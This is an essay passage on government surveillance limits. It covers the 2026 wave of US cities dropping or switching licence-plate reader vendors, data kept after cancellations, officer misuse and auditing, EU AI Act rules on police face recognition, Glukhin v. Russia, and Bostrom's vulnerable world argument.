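Number-plate readers are a partial test of the ratchet, because many American towns tried to get rid of them in 2026. TechSpot reports that Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped the vendor Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Another campaign group, DeFlock, had counted just over 90 cities in total by late August, according to Fortune (2026), so the two groups evidently use different definitions.

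Opposition came from both left and right. The council of Lago Vista, a Texas community that Donald Trump won by 20 points, voted unanimously to end its Flock contract, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). San Diego's council also voted unanimously to shut off its license plate readers, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). In November, voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras in a ballot listed by Crow's Nest.

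Some cities stopped using license plate readers after discovering misuse, which is consistent with the survey. Mountain View, California, turned off its 30 cameras after a police audit found that federal and state agencies had searched its data against city policy (City of Mountain View, *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). Chandler, Arizona, stopped using 40 readers after a routine audit found activity that normal police work could not explain (City of Chandler, *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock’s Automated License Plate Readers*, 2026).

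Other places replaced Flock with Axon, the company that makes Tasers. Denver's leaders said their new system would protect privacy better (CBS News, *Denver city leaders say new Axon surveillance system adds privacy safeguards*). Douglas County, Colorado, will replace 50 Flock cameras and add 50 more (Axios, *Douglas County sheriff drops Flock for Axon*, 2026). Fresno switched in December despite residents' objections (Morano, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, 2026), and Cleveland's council expected to vote on a similar deal on 7 December (Lewis, *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*, 2026).

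Schneier (2026), in *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, doubts that changing supplier makes a difference. A Flock spokeswoman made a similar point to Central Current (2026), a news site in Syracuse, New York, arguing that if the city thought plate readers invaded privacy, it could not install Axon's either. Syracuse's Common Council voted six to three in November to approve seven sites for Axon readers (Reinhardt, *Syracuse Common Council approves installation sites for seven license-plate readers*, 2026). A new contract can still help drivers if it shortens how long data is kept or blocks searches by outside agencies, as Denver's rules are meant to do.

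Elsewhere, governments expanded their networks. North Carolina made its trial of police license plate readers on state roads permanent in July (WSOC TV, *North Carolina makes highway license plate reader pilot program permanent*, 2026). By November the state had more than 3,600 active cameras, and councillors in Lowell, Massachusetts, had voted in a closed session to reactivate 47 of theirs (Crow's Nest, *North Carolina makes plate readers permanent*, 2026). Flock had about 90,000 cameras nationwide in late 2025 (The Record, *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*) and told Axios in August 2026 that it had over 120,000. The network therefore grew by about a third while towns were cancelling, although many of August's cancellations may have come too late to affect the count.

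American towns can remove surveillance equipment, so surveillance is not always permanent once installed. But in these towns, elected councils control the contracts and local journalists report on them. Karpa and Rochlitz were concerned with countries where a national government is dismantling such checks, and cancellations in Texas and California are weak evidence about those countries.

### Cameras that stayed on and data that stayed behind

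Cancelling a contract does not always stop the cameras. Syracuse ordered Flock to remove its readers by 26 May 2026, but police kept using them until 18 June, nine days after Central Current began asking whether they still worked. The Record reports that in Eugene, Oregon, at least one camera stayed active for weeks after the city ordered all 57 turned off. After Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated 16 cameras, Flock's technicians installed two more because nobody had cancelled an old work order. Evanston, Illinois, covered its cameras with plastic bags, but that may not be enough. Police in Excelsior Springs, Missouri, disclosed that bagged cameras were still capturing drivers' data, according to Crow's Nest.

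Removing a camera also does not settle what happens to the data it has already recorded. Central Current found that Syracuse's 2023 contract gives Flock a perpetual right to use "anonymized" data from the city, including to train algorithms, even after the contract ends. Flock says it removes plate numbers, times and coordinates, and that nobody could use what remains to find a particular vehicle. Johannes Himmelreich, a Syracuse University professor who advised the city, doubts this because the street around the car can still reveal where the picture was taken. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, found that Flock's standard terms of February 2026 also included a perpetual right to use customers' data and no longer contained a promise not to sell it, though this does not show that Flock has sold any.

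Syracuse police accidentally opened their database to Flock's national network, and outsiders searched it nearly 4.4 million times. The city cannot take back what other agencies have already seen. In Britain, Merseyside Police unlawfully hold at least 300,000 mugshots past their deletion date, according to Crow's Nest. The ratchet therefore applies more to data than to cameras, and more to photographs than to plate records. A record of someone's car becomes less useful when that person moves house or changes cars, but a photograph can identify an adult for many years.

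### Officers who search for people they know

An August investigation by The Washington Post found more than 50 officers who had been accused, charged or convicted over misuse of license plate readers, Fortune reports. Some had tracked former partners. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that one officer had done so more than 40 times. The count includes only cases that came to light, and even those may not lead to punishment. Florida prosecutors have dropped the charges against the deputy who ran 381 searches on one woman, according to Crow's Nest.

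Auditors can detect such cases from search logs, which record who looked up which plate and when. If an auditor checks a random 1 per cent of searches, the chance of checking at least one of an officer's 40 improper searches is 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The chance is 98 per cent for 381 improper searches and only 1 per cent for a single one. In Syracuse, 1 per cent of the 4.4 million outside searches is 44,000 entries, which would take one person most of a working year to check at two minutes each.

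The auditor also has to recognise an improper search, which is hard if the officer typed "investigation" as the reason. Requiring a valid case number would let software check every entry. In August Flock made its misuse detection compulsory for all customers and cut the default storage period from 30 days to seven in some places.

Internal audits are less useful when an agency's leaders approve of the misuse. ICE officers have scanned cars at random, against their department's privacy rules, according to a report listed in Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). Stopping that would take a court, a legislature or an outside inspector with the power to shut off access.

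### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act limits police face recognition but does not ban it outright, as Gabrielli (2025) notes in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest*. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, except to:

- find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
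- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the application is rejected, they have to stop and delete the results.

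The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. The search must concern a criminal offence, though not necessarily a serious one, and police can seek approval up to 48 hours afterwards. They need no approval to identify a suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not apply at all to systems used only for national security or defence.

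Attending the banned Pride march in Budapest in June 2025 was a minor offence, so the EU AI Act did not allow Hungarian police to use live facial recognition to identify people for attending. The Act gave less protection against identification from recordings, because its rules on recorded footage did not yet apply.

*Glukhin v. Russia* sets a more general limit. Gabrielli describes it as the first judgment by an international court on whether using face recognition data is compatible with human rights. Glukhin, the lone demonstrator on the Moscow metro, had carried a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro several days later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom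 of expression. It found that such an intrusive search was not justified because he had protested peacefully and endangered nobody.

The court did not forbid face recognition in general, and critics cited by Gabrielli consider the judgment too modest. A government with detailed rules and a serious crime to investigate could probably still defend using it. Gabrielli also cites a count of at least 78 countries that used public face recognition between 2012 and 2022. The court now has authority over 46 countries, so at least 32 of those 78 are outside it.

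### An arrest based only on a face match

In the United States, courts often examine police methods only after someone has been harmed by them. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky denied *qualified immunity* to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely because of a face match, according to Crow's Nest. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The judge ruled that arresting someone on an unverified match violates the Constitution.

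Police can still run face searches and use the results as leads. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and denying immunity lets a lawsuit continue without deciding who wins it. If a witness picks the software's candidate from a line-up before the arrest, the detective might argue that the arrest had other support, though this evidence is weak. Even so, officers who may have to pay damages have a stronger reason to check a suspect's alibi before making an arrest.

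### Technical limits

*Short retention* reduces what anyone can search later, including detectives, stalkers and future governments. A car that passes five plate readers a day leaves 150 sightings in a 30-day database and 35 in a seven-day one. New Hampshire makes police delete a reading within three minutes unless it leads to a match or an arrest. Police there can still spot a kidnapper's car if they already know the plate, but they cannot look back to see which cars were near a murder.

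*Separate databases* make it harder to turn a record into a penalty. In the earlier model, an authority with nearly automatic penalties could enforce a demand of up to about 4,110. If separation meant that the authority could link only 10 per cent of identified evaders to the right record, instead of 90 per cent, that limit would fall to about 500. But separation is fragile when it depends on a software setting. Police in Syracuse opened their database to the whole country by mistake.

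*Privacy-preserving credentials* let people prove a fact without giving their names. Suppose a woman must show a website that she is over 18. A government office that already knows her date of birth puts a digital credential on her phone. To make it, the office converts each fact about her into a scrambled code called a hash, which nobody can directly reverse, and signs the list of hashes. Her phone then reveals only the entry "over 18", and the website checks that the entry's hash is on the signed list.

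The office must add a long random number to each fact before hashing it. Otherwise the website could hash the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and find the one that matched her date of birth. Two websites that receive the same signature can also use it to link her visits. Her phone can prevent this by using a new credential each time or by supplying a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows she holds a valid credential without revealing the signature.

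EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and it must let people disclose selected facts, such as their age. A child could still borrow a parent's phone to pass an age check, and a website can still log a visitor's internet address. A wallet also makes it easy to supply a full name, so users need a legal right to refuse when a website asks for more than their age.

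### What surveillance achieves

Flock says its cameras helped with about a million police investigations last year and helped find about 10,000 missing people, though police might have solved many of these cases without them. But removing the cameras can slow investigations. Austin, Texas, ended its contract in June 2025, and the following May its mayor said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree sooner.

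In independent studies, older kinds of surveillance have had real but uneven benefits. In a 2019 review of 40 years of studies, Eric Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with places without them, but they found no clear effect on violent crime. Cameras may do more to solve crimes than to prevent them. Among about 250,000 crimes on British railways, Matthew Ashby found that footage was useful to investigators in 29 per cent of cases, and in 65 per cent of those with footage available. In Denmark, Anne Sofie Tegner Anker and colleagues found that adding people charged with crimes to a DNA database reduced their reoffending in the following year by up to 42 per cent.

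Tax offices benefit a lot from good records. Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied randomly assigned audits in Denmark and found that people evaded tax on about 0.3 per cent of the income that employers, banks and others reported to the tax office, compared with about 42 per cent of the income that people had to report themselves. France used AI to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools, and by 2022 had found more than 20,000 and collected about €10 million. This money pays for services that poor people use more than rich people do. The Danish system gets its results from reports about income, and would gain little from knowing whom taxpayers meet.

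### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom makes a much more far-reaching case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, some people would have done so, and punishing them afterwards would not have saved the cities they destroyed.

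Bostrom argues that surviving such a discovery might require governments to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. He imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones, while AI examines the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global income.

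Partial monitoring would not be enough to prevent disaster. Suppose one person in ten million would try to use the weapon, or 800 people in a world of eight billion. If monitoring stopped 99 per cent of them, eight would succeed on average. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 800, the system could miss no more than about one in 7,600 of these people. A dissident could not hide from a system that thorough, so in this case it is impossible to both preserve people's ability to hide and prevent disaster.

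Governments can often control materials instead of people. They restrict enriched uranium, and many companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. These controls work only if the weapon needs a scarce ingredient or a specialised supplier, which Bostrom's imaginary bomb does not. Better defences, such as vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, would also reduce the damage from an engineered virus, but they would not stop a nuclear explosion.

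The people who run a monitoring system could also use it to seize power, as Bostrom acknowledges. He thinks it might be wise to develop the ability to monitor everyone before it is needed, but he does not claim that a black ball exists or that the world should start monitoring everyone now. He warns that such a system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. If Karpa and Rochlitz are right about the ratchet, that risk is greatest where a future government might switch the system on and never switch it off.

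Bostrom's argument for monitoring everyone is strongest when the threat is a weapon that is cheap, devastating, easy to make without special materials and impossible to defend against. It gives little support to monitoring everyone to catch shoplifters, or even most murderers, because society can survive if some of them escape.

### Limits that protect refusal

Police investigating most serious violence can start from a victim, a place and a time. Ignoring a conscription summons or joining a banned march usually leaves no victim, so the state has to search many people's records to find who did it. Rules that make police start from a particular serious crime should therefore obstruct political control much more than they obstruct a murder investigation.

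| Limit | Effect on people who hide, evade or refuse | Cost in cases of serious violence |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion within minutes | leaves no record to search after a protest | police cannot trace a suspect's earlier movements |
| Deletion after a week | protects only older movements | small if someone reports the crime quickly |
| Court approval, for serious crimes only | blocks searches for marchers and draft evaders | some delay, unless there is an emergency exception |
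| Independent evidence before arrest | protects people who resemble a suspect | a guilty person may stay free during the check |
| Separate databases | a missed summons does not automatically block a loan or a journey | police need an order to combine records |
| No plate readers at all | removes this way of tracking drivers | police lose a fast way to find an abductor's car |

Requiring court approval and deleting records after a week seems a reasonable compromise for plate readers. Police could still search for a violent suspect soon after a crime and ask a court to preserve particular records for longer. Police who use a face search should also need independent evidence before making an arrest.

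These limits also have to cover data that agencies buy. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends closing the loophole that lets the government buy data from brokers, keeping full logs of its use of AI, and automatically flagging suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. It also supports tools that protect citizens from state surveillance, but acknowledges that people could use them to hide collusion.

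A government can get round a rule that limits surveillance to serious crimes by changing what counts as one. In 2023 Russia's supreme court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, which exposed people to prison for taking part in something that has no members or headquarters. Law-following AI would not protect them, because it would apply the new definition. Deleting records is harder to undo than a legal limit, because a new government that can rewrite the law in a day still cannot search what its predecessor destroyed. It can start collecting again, however, and the deletion may already have destroyed evidence that detectives needed to solve an old murder.
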